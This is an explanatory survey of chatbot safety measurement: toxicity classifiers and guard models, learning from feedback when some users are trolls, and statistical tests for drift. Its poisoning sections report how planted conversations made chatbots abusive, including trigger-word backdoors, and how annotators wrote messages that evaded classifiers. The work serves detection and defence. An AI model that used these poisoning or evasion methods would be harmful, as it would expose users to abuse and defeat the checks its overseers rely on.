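When the researchers asked another group to write offensive messages with no classifier to beat, 18 percent of the messages contained a word from a list of obscenities. Among attacks that fooled the classifier, the share was 2.6 percent in the first round and 1.2 percent in the third, so blocking those words would have stopped hardly any of them. The workers trying to fool the classifier relied more on negation, figures of speech and insults that depend on knowledge of the world.

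Any extra training data might have improved the classifier, so Dinan and colleagues trained a comparison model on 3,000 of the freely written messages. On test messages from all three rounds of attack, it reached an F1 of 42 percent, compared with 68 percent for the model trained on attacks. This is good evidence that a classifier learns something from attacks that it doesn't learn from ordinary examples. However, the harmless test messages came from friendly chats between strangers, so the tests don't measure how often the improved model would flag a heated but harmless argument.

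The Wikipedia comments suggest that the hardened classifier would wrongly flag harmless messages more often. On those comments, precision fell from 85 percent for the original model to 71 percent for the model after three rounds, while recall rose from 82 to 86 percent. These figures imply that the false-positive rate more than doubled, to between 3 and 4 percent. If 0.2 percent of messages were abusive, fewer than one flag in twenty would then be correct. An operator who hardens a classifier in this way should also expect the number of flags to jump on the day of the update, even if the chatbot has not changed.

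In a fourth round, workers saw part of a conversation and had to continue it offensively. Their average score against the best classifier from the earlier rounds went back up to 2.89. They could now write replies that were hurtful only because of the previous message. In one case, a person says they love to read, and the reply is that menus don't count. A BERT model given both the conversation and the reply, marked as separate, reached an F1 of 66 percent on such messages, compared with 59 percent for one given only the reply. The simple word-averaging model got worse when given the conversation, presumably because it could not distinguish who had said what.

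### How chat differed from comments

Si and colleagues supplied more evidence that a comment's score is a weak guide to what happens in a chat. They tested a smaller and a larger chatbot with posts from 4chan, and used Perspective to rate both posts and replies. A post rated harmless drew a reply rated toxic in 5.21 percent of all exchanges with the smaller chatbot and 2.68 percent with the larger. The smaller chatbot replied toxically to 7 percent of the harmless posts and 11 percent of the toxic ones, while the larger did so to 4 and 15 percent.

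They then trained a text generator to write more of these harmless-looking queries and tested it on three chatbots that were not used in its training. Between 3 and 8 percent of the queries that Perspective rated harmless drew a toxic reply. A company that checks only what users type would not have caught them. Perspective did all the scoring, though, and it probably rated some abusive posts as harmless.

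Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Multi-Turn Toxic Behaviors in Open-Domain Chatbots*, moved from single queries to conversations of five turns. In one example, they sent five sentences to the chatbot DialoGPT. When they sent each sentence separately, Perspective scored every answer below 0.5, the usual threshold. When they sent all five in a single conversation, the answer to the last sentence scored 0.67 instead of 0.34.

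Overall, existing tools judged as safe 82 percent of the individual non-toxic sentences that elicited toxic behaviour in a conversation. These tools test whether a sentence provokes a toxic reply when a user sends it alone, and most of these sentences don't. The figure is therefore not the share of abuse that classifiers miss. The result is a strong argument against vetting inputs one at a time, but not against scoring the chatbot's replies, which is how Chen and colleagues recognised the toxic behaviour.

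Prompts to chatbots also look different from comments. In *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) labelled about 10,000 prompts that people had typed into a public demonstration of Vicuna, an openly available chatbot, in spring 2023. (The paper is unrelated to Chen and colleagues' attack tool of the same name.) About 7 percent of the prompts were toxic. At its recommended threshold of 0.7, Perspective caught only 2.7 percent of the toxic prompts, though 91 percent of those it flagged were toxic. HateBERT, an academic classifier, caught 77 percent of the toxic prompts, but only 6 percent of those it flagged were toxic.

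The training data explains much of this. Lin and colleagues trained one model on six older datasets combined and an identical one on half of their own prompts. On the remaining prompts, the model trained on older data reached an F1 of 43 percent, and the other reached 72 percent. Perspective also failed partly because it scores rudeness, and a courteous request for hateful text isn't rude. Its 2.7 percent figure therefore doesn't apply to abusive replies, which are more like the comments it learned from.

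### Guard models

These results all concern chatbots and classifiers that are several years old. Companies now mostly use guard models, which are language models that classify a prompt or an answer according to a written policy. In some, the policy is fixed in training. *LPG* (2026) puts Llama Guard 3 and Google's ShieldGemma in this group. Others accept a new policy each time they run. *CourtGuard* (2026) reports that the operator of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard supplies a general instruction, then the policy, then the exchange to classify. The model writes out its reasoning, then gives a separate verdict. An operator who decides that sarcasm at a user's expense is abuse can add this to the policy instead of relabelling thousands of comments.

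Guard models have also dealt with one clear weakness of Perspective, because most of them process the user's message along with the chatbot's answer. This gives them a chance of recognising "I agree" as harmful when it follows an insult. Their performance depends heavily on the test. The table gives F1 scores in percent from *RealGuard* (2026) for recognising harmful answers.

| Guard model | SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | WildGuardTest | XSTest | Weighted average of five tests |
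|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 44.9 | 67.7 | 70.7 | 90.4 | 65.1 |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 43.7 | 69.8 | 66.7 | 89.0 | 64.4 |
| WildGuard | 64.1 | 84.1 | 75.6 | 94.7 | 77.9 |
| Qwen3Guard (4B) | 64.3 | 85.2 | 78.2 | 92.4 | 78.8 |
| Roblox Guard 1.0 | 70.5 | 87.6 | 80.4 | 86.9 | 81.4 |

Llama Guard 3's scores range from 45 to 90 percent across tests, a wider gap than that between the best and worst guards on any single test here. Its larger successor is no better. Average recall is 54 percent for Llama Guard 3 and 86 percent for Roblox Guard, but Roblox Guard's average F1, recall and accuracy together imply, very roughly, that it also flagged a fifth of the harmless answers. That rate should be much lower in ordinary chat, because test designers choose harmless answers that are easy to mistake for harmful ones. With a base rate of 0.2 percent, the rate of false alarms in ordinary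 chat is the most important number, but it can't be calculated from the published scores. "Harmful" in these tests also covers things like instructions for making weapons, so the scores are only an indirect guide to how well a guard recognises insults.

*TRACE* (2026) compares 18 guard models and finds that the balance between wrongly flagging safe content and missing unsafe content varies widely. The ShieldGemma models and Llama Guard 2 make the first error far more often than the second. Two newer guards that otherwise rank among the best fell to F1 scores of 35 and 30 percent on final answers under one type of attack.

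A less visible fault, but one that matters more for drift, is that a guard may judge only the prompt. In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) suspected that such a guard can still do well in tests, because most harmful answers in the usual data follow prompts that invite them and are harmful from the first word. They wrote matched pairs in which the same prompt has one safe and one unsafe answer, so a guard can get both right only by using the answer. A guard they had trained on 478,532 conventional examples got 13.9 percent of the pairs right.

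A guard of this kind responds to $p_t$, the mix of inputs that users send, and hardly at all to $a_t(x)$, the chance of an abusive answer to input $x$. The flag rate would climb if more users became hostile while the chatbot stayed polite, but it might barely move if the chatbot began to insult people who asked it ordinary questions.

Lenin and colleagues then trained the guard further on 106,043 answers based on its mistakes, about half of them safe, and averaged the weights of the old and new versions. Average F1 over six tests rose from 72.8 to 83.6 percent, and false positives fell by 38 percent. The researchers work for the company that makes the guard, and nobody else has yet confirmed these figures. The matched-pair test requires few resources, so any operator can repeat it on whatever guard it uses.

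### Disagreement, dialect and the threshold

Every classifier learns from people's labels, and people disagree. In a trial by Lin and colleagues, four researchers labelled the same 720 prompts and agreed on 96.11 percent. If this figure counts prompts, they disagreed on 28, while only about 52 of the 720 turned out to be toxic. When abuse is rare, most texts are plainly harmless and people agree on them, so the overall rate hides how often they disagree about the rest. All four researchers also worked on the same project and discussed their conflicts until they settled them. A more varied group would probably have disagreed more.

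The labels also depend on the instructions given to annotators. Hartmann and colleagues note that Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable *and* likely to make people leave a discussion, but its annotators could apply the label if either part held. The definition also assumes that toxicity drives people away. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which people spent less time on social media after researchers removed toxic posts from their feeds, so toxic text may make some readers leave but keep others reading.

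Labels and training texts together can make a classifier unfair to particular groups. Jigsaw found early on that Perspective gave a high toxicity score to a man's plain statement that he is gay, and published the finding. Hartmann and colleagues collect later studies in which Perspective flagged African-American English and reclaimed slurs too readily while missing much of the hatred aimed at minorities. Perspective also scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97. Jigsaw never documented who its annotators were, so outsiders cannot tell whether the annotators, their instructions or the choice of texts caused these errors.

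This bias can make a learning chatbot appear to become more abusive when it has not. If many speakers of African-American English join and the chatbot picks up their way of writing, its average toxicity score may rise even though it is no ruder to anyone. If the chatbot starts to insult people in Hindi, the score may hardly change.

Even a classifier without these biases would leave open where to set the threshold. Perspective's score isn't a probability that the text is abusive in ordinary use, because Jigsaw normalises it on a set in which half the texts are toxic. Suppose a score $s$ were exactly the probability of abuse in such a set. Bayes' rule gives the probability $p$ at any other base rate $b$:

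$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{s}{1-s}\cdot\frac{b}{1-b}$$

For a score of 0.9 and a base rate of 0.2 percent, $p$ is about 1.8 percent. The same score gives a different $p$ for chatbots with different base rates, and for a single chatbot when its base rate changes.

Knowing $p$ would still not settle the matter, because the two kinds of error do different amounts of harm. Let $c_f$ be the harm of blocking a harmless reply and $c_m$ the harm of letting an abusive one through. Blocking does less expected harm than passing when

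$$p > \frac{c_f}{c_f + c_m}$$

A company that considers a missed insult twenty times as bad as a needless block should block any message for which $p$ is above about 5 percent, while one that considers them equally bad should block only above 50 percent. The first choice could be right for a children's toy and the second for a crime novelist's writing aid. No measurement can decide between the values behind these choices, and if annotators disagree about what abuse is, $p$ also depends on whose labels count. Someone who only wants to detect drift can partly avoid these problems, because a slightly high or low threshold still reveals a change as long as it stays fixed.

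### When the scoring tool itself drifts

A fixed threshold doesn't help if the classifier's scores change over time. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored old texts with Perspective, the number rated toxic fell by nearly half. They also checked how this affected comparisons between models, using HELM, a public Stanford benchmark that had stored Perspective's scores for the answers of 37 language models. They rescored the same answers in April 2023, when the benchmark was about six months old. The share rated toxic changed for 13 models, and 24 models moved in the ranking. One OpenAI model went from 35th to 23rd place, where 1st is the least toxic.

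The changes weren't uniform. Answers from recently added models kept their scores, while some older ones were scored as less toxic than before. An operator therefore can't correct a chart of a chatbot's toxicity by multiplying all the old values by one factor. A control set of old texts will show that the tool has changed, but the operator has to rescore the chatbot's own stored answers to make old and new values comparable.

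Jigsaw had reasons to update Perspective. New slurs and coded words appear, and a classifier that never changes will miss more of them every year, just as a block list does. But Jigsaw kept no old version available for comparison, and Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement that explained the shift. An operator who has both versions can run them on the same answers for a while and see how much of a rise comes from the new one.

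Guard models with openly available weights make this possible, since anyone can keep a copy of the exact model. OpenAI's moderation service doesn't, according to Hartmann and colleagues, because the model may change while the name users call it by stays the same. They add that the written policy is now also part of the measuring instrument, and that people track its versions no more carefully than they tracked versions of models. If someone adds a sentence about sarcasm to the policy in March, April's abuse rate isn't comparable with February's.

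They also describe developers using Perspective to clean a model's training data and then to grade the model, so that whatever Perspective missed went unnoticed both times. An operator who uses one classifier both to clean a learning chatbot's retraining data and to monitor its replies runs the same risk. In addition, no classifier will flag training data that contains nothing abusive.

Nobody will be able to score text with Perspective once it closes. Hartmann and colleagues have released its scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 public datasets, so researchers will be able to compare a successor with it on those texts. A company that has tracked its own chatbot with Perspective has until 31 December 2026 to score a sample of its stored answers with both Perspective and its replacement. After that, it can't tell whether a change in scores comes from the new tool or from the chatbot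 unless it rescores the whole archive with the replacement.

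## Learning from live users when some of them are trolls, 2019 to 2026

A toxicity classifier scores a text without regard to who wrote it. But a company that retrains a chatbot on its users' conversations usually knows which messages came from the same person. It can use this to separate helpers, who talk to the chatbot and rate it in good faith, from trolls, who deliberately give it bad input or feedback. Researchers at Meta tried this in 2022. A group at Virginia Tech then measured how much abuse a chatbot learns when hostile users supply part of its training data, which nobody could establish for Tay.

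### What BlenderBot 3's users taught it

In 2019, Hancock and colleagues built a "self-feeding chatbot", which drew new training data from its own conversations. According to Xu and colleagues, a model estimated from the wording of each user's reply whether the chatbot's last answer had been good, and these estimates were used to label the data for retraining. This method didn't need users to press a rating button or annotators to be paid, but if a user responded to an insult with delight, the insult would be labelled a good answer.

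*BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a chatbot whose users could rate each of its messages with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A thumbs down opened a menu of reasons, such as off topic, nonsensical or rude, after which the chatbot apologised and sometimes asked what it should have done better. The chatbot's safety classifier and a keyword list also checked users' messages, and the chatbot changed the subject when one was flagged. Meta called the project continual learning, but the chatbot did not change while people talked to it. Meta planned to retrain it in large batches, which leaves time to clean the data and test each new version.

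Between 5 August and 17 November 2022, users shared about 227,000 conversations. Almost a third of users gave at least one rating, but they rated fewer than 5 percent of the chatbot's replies. Crowdworkers hired by Xu and colleagues judged a sample of messages from both sides. They rated 83 percent of the chatbot's messages good, compared with 66 percent of the users', and found 10.3 percent of users' messages inappropriate, more than nine times the chatbot's rate. A chatbot that imitated these users without a filter would therefore learn from text that was inappropriate much more often than its own.

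Users' ratings were more trustworthy than their messages. Even in adversarial conversations, crowdworkers approved of 81 percent of the replies that users had liked and 77 percent of those that users had not rated. The gap is small, but it is in the direction expected if users rated honestly, and Xu and colleagues conclude that much of the feedback in hostile conversations was sincere.

The mix of users also changed quickly. Before the release, Meta ran a small trial with users recruited through advertisements, who provoked the chatbot much less. After press coverage and social media posts, many conversations turned to divisive politics or to Meta and its chief executive. Defences that a company sets during a quiet trial may therefore not suit the users who arrive after release.

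Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on the raw ratings, and it correctly told good replies from bad ones 80.7 percent of the time. When they dropped users whose ratings disagreed too often with the model's predictions, accuracy rose to 82.0 percent. Training on crowdworkers' labels gave 88.8 percent, with only about a quarter as many labels as ratings.

They then retrained a small version of the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model rated highly and avoid those it rated poorly. Predicted approval rose from 83 to 90 percent, but the share of safe replies fell from 64.2 to 59.8 percent in the most hostile conversations and hardly changed in milder ones. Xu and colleagues suggest that approval reflects many things besides safety, and that some of the approved replies may have been unsafe.

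Training the chatbot to decline politely in conversations where it had said something unsafe, while still replying normally in ordinary ones, did help. After this training, 99.6 percent of its replies in the most hostile conversations were rated safe. However, the same classifier picked the unsafe examples for training and scored the result, so the figure may be too high.

They also retrained that classifier on labelled messages from the live chatbot. Its F1 score for unsafe text in such messages rose from 51 to 98 percent. The old version had been running on the live site, so the unsafe replies in this test were ones it had already missed, which exaggerates the gain. On the hard messages that crowdworkers had written for Dinan and colleagues, the classifier's score fell from 86 to 79 percent.

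### SafetyMix and its trolls

Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, studied how false labels damage a safety classifier that a company trains on messages its users have labelled safe or unsafe. Their benchmark, SafetyMix, uses real messages from Dinan and colleagues' collection, about a tenth of them abusive. Half of the collection is ordinary text, and half is "hard" text that crowdworkers wrote to be difficult for a classifier. Simulated users each submit about ten labelled messages. In each experiment, half of the users are helpers, who submit ordinary text and label it correctly, and the other half are trolls of a single type.

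| Type of troll | Submits | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary text | Wrong 80% of the time |
| Master | Hard text | Wrong 80% of the time |
| Lazy | Ordinary text | Random 80% of the time |
| Safe | Both kinds | Always "safe" |
| Unsafe | Both kinds | Always "unsafe" |
| Gaslight | Only hard, abusive text | Always "safe" |

Each training set had only 200 messages, from about 20 users, because more data would have made the task too easy. Ju and colleagues tested the resulting classifier on 1,000 ordinary messages with correct labels. They gave abusive and safe messages equal weight in the error rate, so random guessing would have an error rate of 50 percent.

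Most of their defences use cross-validation. The developer divides the data into several parts, trains a model on all but one, and uses it to predict the labels in the part left out. Repeating this for every part gives a prediction for each message from a model that wasn't trained on it. If the prediction and the user's label disagree, the label is suspect.

The developer can clean the data by example, removing every suspect message, or by user, removing everything from users whose labels disagree with the predictions more often than a set cut-off. A combined method removes everything from the worst users and then the suspect messages from everyone else.

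Ju and colleagues also tried a softer method, which never bans anyone but takes each user's record into account. Let $y$ be 1 if the user labelled a message unsafe and 0 if safe, and let $p$ be the predicted probability that it is unsafe. The trust in that label is

$$f = y\,p + (1-y)(1-p)$$

which is the probability that the model gives to the user's own answer. The message's final score is

$$\text{score} = \alpha f + (1-\alpha)\,g$$

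where $g$ is the average of $f$ over the same user's *other* messages. The developer removes messages whose score falls below a threshold.

Suppose Ann and Bob each label a borderline message as safe, and the model gives both messages a 55 percent probability of being unsafe. Then $f$ is 0.45 for each. Ann's other labels have trust values of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.85, averaging 0.85. Bob's are 0.20, 0.40 and 0.30, averaging 0.30. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, Ann's message scores 0.65 and Bob's 0.375. A threshold of 0.5 keeps Ann's message and removes Bob's, whereas applying the same threshold to $f$ alone would remove both.

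Ju and colleagues contradict themselves about $\alpha$. In their formula, setting it to 1 ignores the user's history, but when they describe a test on real conversations, they write that setting it to 0 does. Shuster and colleagues define the score differently, adding $\alpha$ times the *sum* of the user's other trust values to $f$. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 does ignore the history in that version, so the test may have used it. Anyone who reuses the method with the wrong setting would ignore either the history or the message itself. Using a sum also gives a user's history more weight as they send more messages.

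The table gives error rates in percent. "Perfect removal" means that the developer knows which labels are false.

| Trolls | No defence | Remove examples | Remove users and examples | Soft score | Perfect removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Standard | 31 | 19 | 12 | 15 | 8 |
| Master | 29 | 18 | 11 | 14 | 5 |
| Lazy | 16 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| Safe | 21 | 20 | 10 | 17 | 6 |
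| Unsafe | 22 | 21 | 10 | 21 | 5 |
| Gaslight | 21 | 31 | 28 | 30 | 5 |

When half of the users are standard trolls, about 40 percent of all labels are wrong. Removing suspect examples lowers the error from 31 to 19 percent, and removing the worst users as well lowers it to 12 percent. Removing users without checking the remaining examples lowers the error only to 23 percent, partly because it discards the correct labels that most trolls also supply.

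Even the best method, which found 83 percent of the standard trolls' false labels, removed many correctly labeled messages, which made up nearly half of its removals. The averages come from five or ten runs on small training sets, so differences of a point or two mean little, but using people's records gives a large advantage against most types of troll.

### Why gaslight trolls get through

None of the methods beat plain training against gaslight trolls. One method, which trains towards a mixture of the user's label and the model's own prediction, tied with plain training at 21 percent, and the others did worse.

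Cross-validation works only if the model is right more often than the trolls are. With gaslight trolls, a training set of 200 messages contains about 110 abusive ones. Ten of these come from helpers, who label them correctly, and a hundred come from trolls, who label them "safe". Whichever part of the set the developer leaves out, the model learns from the rest that cleverly worded abuse is safe. Its predictions then agree with the trolls' labels, which makes the trolls look honest.

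In the worked example, suppose the model gives each of a gaslight troll's messages a 10 percent probability of being unsafe. The troll's labels and record then all have a trust value of 0.9. Each message therefore scores 0.9, and the troll looks more reliable than Ann. If Ann labelled one of those messages "unsafe", her label would have a trust value of 0.1 and a score of 0.475, so the method would remove it. In SafetyMix, helpers see only ordinary text and never label such messages. Ju and colleagues think the lack of any correctly labelled hard abuse may be part of the problem.

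Removing whole users eliminated 63 percent of the gaslight trolls' false labels and no correct ones, yet the error rose to 38 percent, the worst in the benchmark. Ju and colleagues do not explain why. They also used messages from the same mix of users to decide when to stop training and which settings to use, and false labels in those messages could have led them to choose badly.

Ordinary chat logs have the same structure as data from gaslight trolls, because users don't label their own messages and a developer who trains a chatbot to imitate them in effect accepts every message as safe. Ju and colleagues therefore tried the soft score on 527 messages from 81 BlenderBot 3 conversations, where crowdworkers had marked the poor messages. They replaced the cross-validated model with a classifier others had already trained on clean labels, so the trolls could not mislead it. At several settings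 of $\alpha$, using the person's other messages gave a better balance of precision and recall than judging each message alone. This supports the method, but the sample is small, and "poor" included messages that were merely off topic.

### Liars who can be corrected

Cross-validation also relies on there being enough helpers to set the standard. *Learning to love diligent trolls* (Ilagan, 2023) removes that requirement by having several users rate each message. The idea comes from exam marking, where a statistical model can adjust for differences in graders' strictness from the grades alone.

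The model, called latent class analysis, assumes that the messages fall into two groups and that each user has a fixed probability of rating a message "safe" in each group. It starts with a guess, assigns the messages to groups, re-estimates every user's probabilities from those assignments, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. Two people who often rate the same messages and always disagree must have opposite rating habits. The ratings alone can't show which one is the troll, so Ilagan assumes the larger group of messages is the safe one.

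In his simulations, 50 users rated 200 messages, with five ratings per message. Either 50 or 90 percent of the users were trolls. "Diligent" trolls reversed the correct label 80 or 95 percent of the time, while "lazy" trolls chose labels at random at the same rates. When 90 percent of the users were diligent trolls who reversed 95 percent of labels, the method recovered the correct labels with high accuracy, and it always beat a majority vote. When 90 percent were lazy trolls, it did badly, sometimes worse than a majority vote.

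A consistent liar's labels are as informative as a helpful user's once the system is known to need to reverse them, whereas random labels contain almost no information. This follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose one message in ten is unsafe and three users call a message safe. If all three are known to reverse 95 percent of their labels, each "safe" multiplies the odds that the message is unsafe by $0.95/0.05 = 19$, and together they raise the probability from 10 percent to 99.9 percent. If all three instead answer at random 95 percent of the time and correctly otherwise, each is right 52.5 percent of the time, and their three labels only lower the probability to 7.6 percent.

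The method required each person to rate about 20 messages, five times as many as if each message were rated once, and many of these would come from other people's private conversations. The model also can't use ratings from anyone who gives every message the same label. That excludes trolls who call everything safe, but if 10 percent of messages are unsafe, about one honest user in eight would see only safe messages among their 20, label them all safe, and be excluded too. A troll who understood the method would answer at random. Ilagan lacked the computing resources to compare the method directly with cross-validation.

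### Poisoning a chatbot's next version

SafetyMix measures how well a classifier learns from bad labels. *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots* (Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues, 2023) instead tested how a chatbot behaves. It simulated dialog-based learning, with programs playing the users, and made some of the conversations abusive. This is a form of data poisoning, which means planting examples in training data to change what a model learns.

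The researchers used two small chatbots. One was an early version of BlenderBot, which Meta had trained on conversations chosen for empathy and other good traits. The other, DD-BART, was a general language model they had trained on everyday dialogues. They generated 24,000 conversations for each, retrained it once on a random half of the resulting examples, and repeated this five times. Following Hancock and colleagues, they trained only on the users' side so the chatbot would not learn its own mistakes. They poisoned between 1 and 40 percent of the conversations.

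The table gives the percentage of abusive answers when the abusive text came from a second chatbot built to produce it. This source was the most effective at causing abusive answers to clean inputs, probably because its insults fitted the conversation. Random sentences from a collection of abusive tweets had much less effect on the answers to clean inputs.

| Conversations poisoned | BlenderBot, clean inputs | BlenderBot, hostile inputs | DD-BART, clean inputs | DD-BART, hostile inputs |
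|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| 1% | 0.20 | 4.64 | 0.12 | 9.58 |
| 10% | 2.66 | 24.38 | 3.42 | 37.80 |
| 30% | 7.60 | 40.06 | 21.98 | 60.52 |

These figures are probably too low, because the classifier that counted the abusive answers had a recall of 65.9 percent in its own tests. If it had the same recall here, BlenderBot's true rate would be about 11 percent, not 7.60.

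Thirty percent seems a high share of conversations to poison, given that about a tenth of the messages from BlenderBot 3's users were inappropriate. The 10 percent row is perhaps the closest to what a chatbot would face if it trained on those users' messages without a filter, though "inappropriate" is a broader category than abuse.

The 1 percent row matters for detecting drift. With a probe set of 1,000 clean inputs, BlenderBot's expected number of abusive answers rises from 0.4 to 2, which could easily be chance. With 1,000 hostile inputs, the increase is obvious, from about 6 to 46. A probe set of only clean inputs therefore omits the hostile ones, where the damage appears first.

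Weeks and colleagues suspect that BlenderBot resisted better than DD-BART because its original training included kind conversations. That is plausible, but their comparison can't isolate the cause, because BlenderBot was also larger and they retrained the two models with different settings and simulated users.

### Abuse that waits for a trigger

In a second set of experiments, Weeks and colleagues tried to make the chatbot abusive only when a message contained a particular trigger word. The poisoned conversations paired that word with abuse so that the next version would learn the link. With 30 percent of conversations poisoned, BlenderBot answered abusively 99.50 percent of the time when the trigger was present and 0.58 percent when it was absent.

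If the trigger occurs in one of every 10,000 ordinary messages, triggered abuse adds only 0.01 percentage points to the rate of abuse in the logs. Someone who reads 1,000 randomly chosen responses would have about a one in ten chance of seeing any that followed the trigger. A probe set that doesn't include the trigger word will never reveal the abuse, however often the developer runs it.

However, BlenderBot's 0.58 percent rate of abusive answers to clean inputs was still far above the 0.04 percent rate without poisoning. A probe set of 10,000 clean inputs would produce about 58 abusive answers instead of 4, so the developer would know that something had changed but would greatly underestimate how bad it was. With 1 percent of conversations poisoned, the rate on clean inputs was only 0.08 percent, but the trigger also worked only 7.44 percent of the time.

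The trigger worked on BlenderBot only when the abusive training text was fairly repetitive. With more varied text, the trigger produced abuse 2.18 percent of the time, even at 30 percent poisoning. A defender can therefore look for repetition, since software can find near-duplicates without recognising them as abusive.

Filtering the training data with a toxicity classifier stopped most of the straightforward attacks. Abusive answers to clean inputs fell to zero for both chatbots, and triggered abuse almost disappeared, because the filter only had to remove enough examples to break the link between the trigger and abuse. But Weeks and colleagues used the same classifier to filter the data and to count the abusive answers. When they filtered with Perspective instead, 1.42 percent of BlenderBot's answers to clean inputs and 10.80 percent of its answers to hostile ones were still abusive. All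 the filters were less effective against text adapted to mislead a classifier.

They left user-level defences out of the study, so it doesn't show whether a trust score like the one Ju and colleagues tested would have stopped the attack. Such a score would probably help against a few persistent accounts, but it would help less against somebody who spread the abuse over many new accounts, since none of them would have a history.

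### Training when the classifier misses things

Three years later, a group that included several of the same researchers proposed a defence in *Optimus* (Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026). The defence assumes that any toxicity classifier will miss some abuse, and aims to stop the chatbot from learning that abuse.

Optimus runs a classifier over the training examples, each a conversation and the reply to be learned. It keeps the flagged examples but replaces their replies, either with one stock sentence or with a considerate answer that a language model writes for that conversation. The chatbot then trains on the repaired data, so it practices answering provocation well, which it would not do if the developer deleted those examples.

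Then comes a second round of training, which uses direct preference optimisation, a method for teaching a model to prefer one answer to another. For each flagged conversation $x$, it takes the new reply $h$ and the original abusive reply $u$, and adjusts the chatbot $\pi$ to increase

$$\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(h\mid x)}{\pi_0(h\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(u\mid x)}{\pi_0(u\mid x)}\right)$$

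Here $\pi_0$ is a frozen copy of the chatbot from before this round, and $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The expression grows when the considerate reply becomes more likely than it was and the abusive one less likely. The constant $\beta$ controls how far the chatbot may move from the frozen copy. Cheruvu and colleagues argue that this training teaches the chatbot a general preference, so it also learns to avoid abuse that the classifier didn't flag.

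Of the three models tested, Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, was the hardest to protect. The table shows what percentage of its answers in hostile conversations were abusive, with Perspective as the classifier. The last column covers subtler failures: agreeing with abuse, giving bigoted opinions and ignoring signs of distress.

| Training | Insults, threats and hate | Subtler failures |
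|---|---|---|
| No abuse in the data | 8.8 | 13.1 |
| Abuse in the data, no defence | 50.8 | 59.6 |
| Flagged examples deleted | 29.0 | 51.7 |
| Flagged replies replaced | 14.9 | 16.9 |
| Replaced, then preference training | 6.2 | 7.7 |

Deleting what Perspective flagged barely reduced the subtler failures, as expected from a tool that detects rudeness. The full procedure brought both rates below those of a model trained on data with no abuse at this stage. Preference training alone can't do this. In a test on the subtler failures with a different classifier, 31 percent of answers were still abusive after preference training without the developer's replacement replies, compared with 3 percent after the full procedure.

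Cheruvu and colleagues also repeated the DD-BART experiment with the text adapted to mislead classifiers. In hostile conversations, 55 percent of answers were abusive without a defence, 18 percent with the strongest filter from the earlier study, and 0.6 percent with Optimus. Triggered abuse fell from 62 to 0.04 percent. This is the best result against poisoned retraining in these studies, although it comes from the group that built the defence.

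The Optimus paper claims that its method can tolerate a classifier that misses 85 percent of one kind of abuse, but its figures support this only for the less common kinds. When the classifier missed 85 percent of the replies that agreed with abuse, the largest group in that data, 46 percent of the chatbot's answers were still abusive. When it missed 55 percent of them, 28 percent of the answers were abusive, still twice the rate of a model trained on clean data. This weakness is realistic because a classifier can easily overlook an "I agree" in reply to an abusive message.

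The models are small and several years old. Optimus removes only abuse that the chatbot would have learned from the new data, not abuse it had already learned. Training also took about twice as long, not counting the time to write the replacement replies.

### More than one round

A learning chatbot retrains more than once, but Weeks and colleagues retrained each chatbot only a single time. Ju and colleagues left open whether errors would build up over repeated cycles or the system would correct itself.

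Xu and colleagues ran three rounds of retraining on the full-sized BlenderBot 3, leaving out approved examples from users who had written unsafe messages. In a sample of safe conversations, the share of inappropriate replies was 1.3 percent before retraining and 1.3, 0.6 and 0.4 percent after successive rounds. But all three rounds used the same logs, so no new trolls could react to the improved chatbot. Shuster and colleagues report that retraining on feedback from earlier rounds improved a chatbot further, but their users were paid crowdworkers. Both results are encouraging about repeated learning from cleaned or friendly data, but neither study tested repeated learning with trolls present in every round.

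A simple model shows what such a test would need to measure. Let $A_n$ be the chatbot's abuse rate on a fixed probe set after $n$ rounds, and suppose that

$$A_{n+1} = c + k A_n$$

where $c$ is the abuse newly learned from trolls who get past the defences, and $k$ is the share of existing abuse that carries over into the next version. The number $k$ could be well below 1 if users report abuse and the developer trains against it. It could exceed 1 if an abusive chatbot provokes users into writing more abuse, which it then learns. When $k$ is below 1, the rate settles at $c/(1-k)$, and when $k$ is 1 or more, it keeps rising.

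With $c$ at 0.2 percent and $k$ at 0.5, a chatbot that starts by giving abusive answers 0.2 percent of the time never exceeds 0.4 percent. With $k$ at 0.9, the rate climbs towards 2 percent, but no single round adds more than 0.18 percentage points. On a probe set of 1,000 inputs, that is fewer than two extra abusive answers per version, so a developer who compared each version only with the previous one would pass them all. After ten rounds, the chatbot would give about 14 abusive answers on the same probe set, compared with 2 for the original.

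## Statistical tests for gradual change, and their use on chatbots

A developer who compares each version of a chatbot only with the last one ignores most of the evidence. One small rise in abusive replies could easily be chance, but a long run of small rises probably isn't. Factories faced this problem long before chatbot developers did, because machines go out of adjustment slowly. According to *Quickest Change Detection* (2012), the control charts of the 1920s and 1930s tested each measurement separately. In 1954, the Cambridge statistician E. S. Page published a test that adds up the evidence from many measurements.

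### Page's cumulative sum

Page's test, usually called CUSUM, needs a normal abuse rate and a higher rate that should cause an alarm. This example uses 0.04 and 0.20 percent, the rates at which BlenderBot answered clean inputs abusively before and after Weeks and colleagues poisoned 1 percent of its training conversations. For now, the example assumes that a perfect detector labels every response as abusive or harmless.

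Each response $x$ gets a score

$$Z = \ln\frac{P_1(x)}{P_0(x)}$$

where $P_0(x)$ is the probability of such a response at the normal rate and $P_1(x)$ its probability at the higher rate. An abusive response is five times as likely at the higher rate, so it scores $\ln 5$, or 1.61. A harmless response is very slightly less likely, so it scores −0.0016. The test keeps a running sum that can't fall below zero,

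$$W_n = \max(0,\; W_{n-1} + Z_n), \qquad W_0 = 0$$

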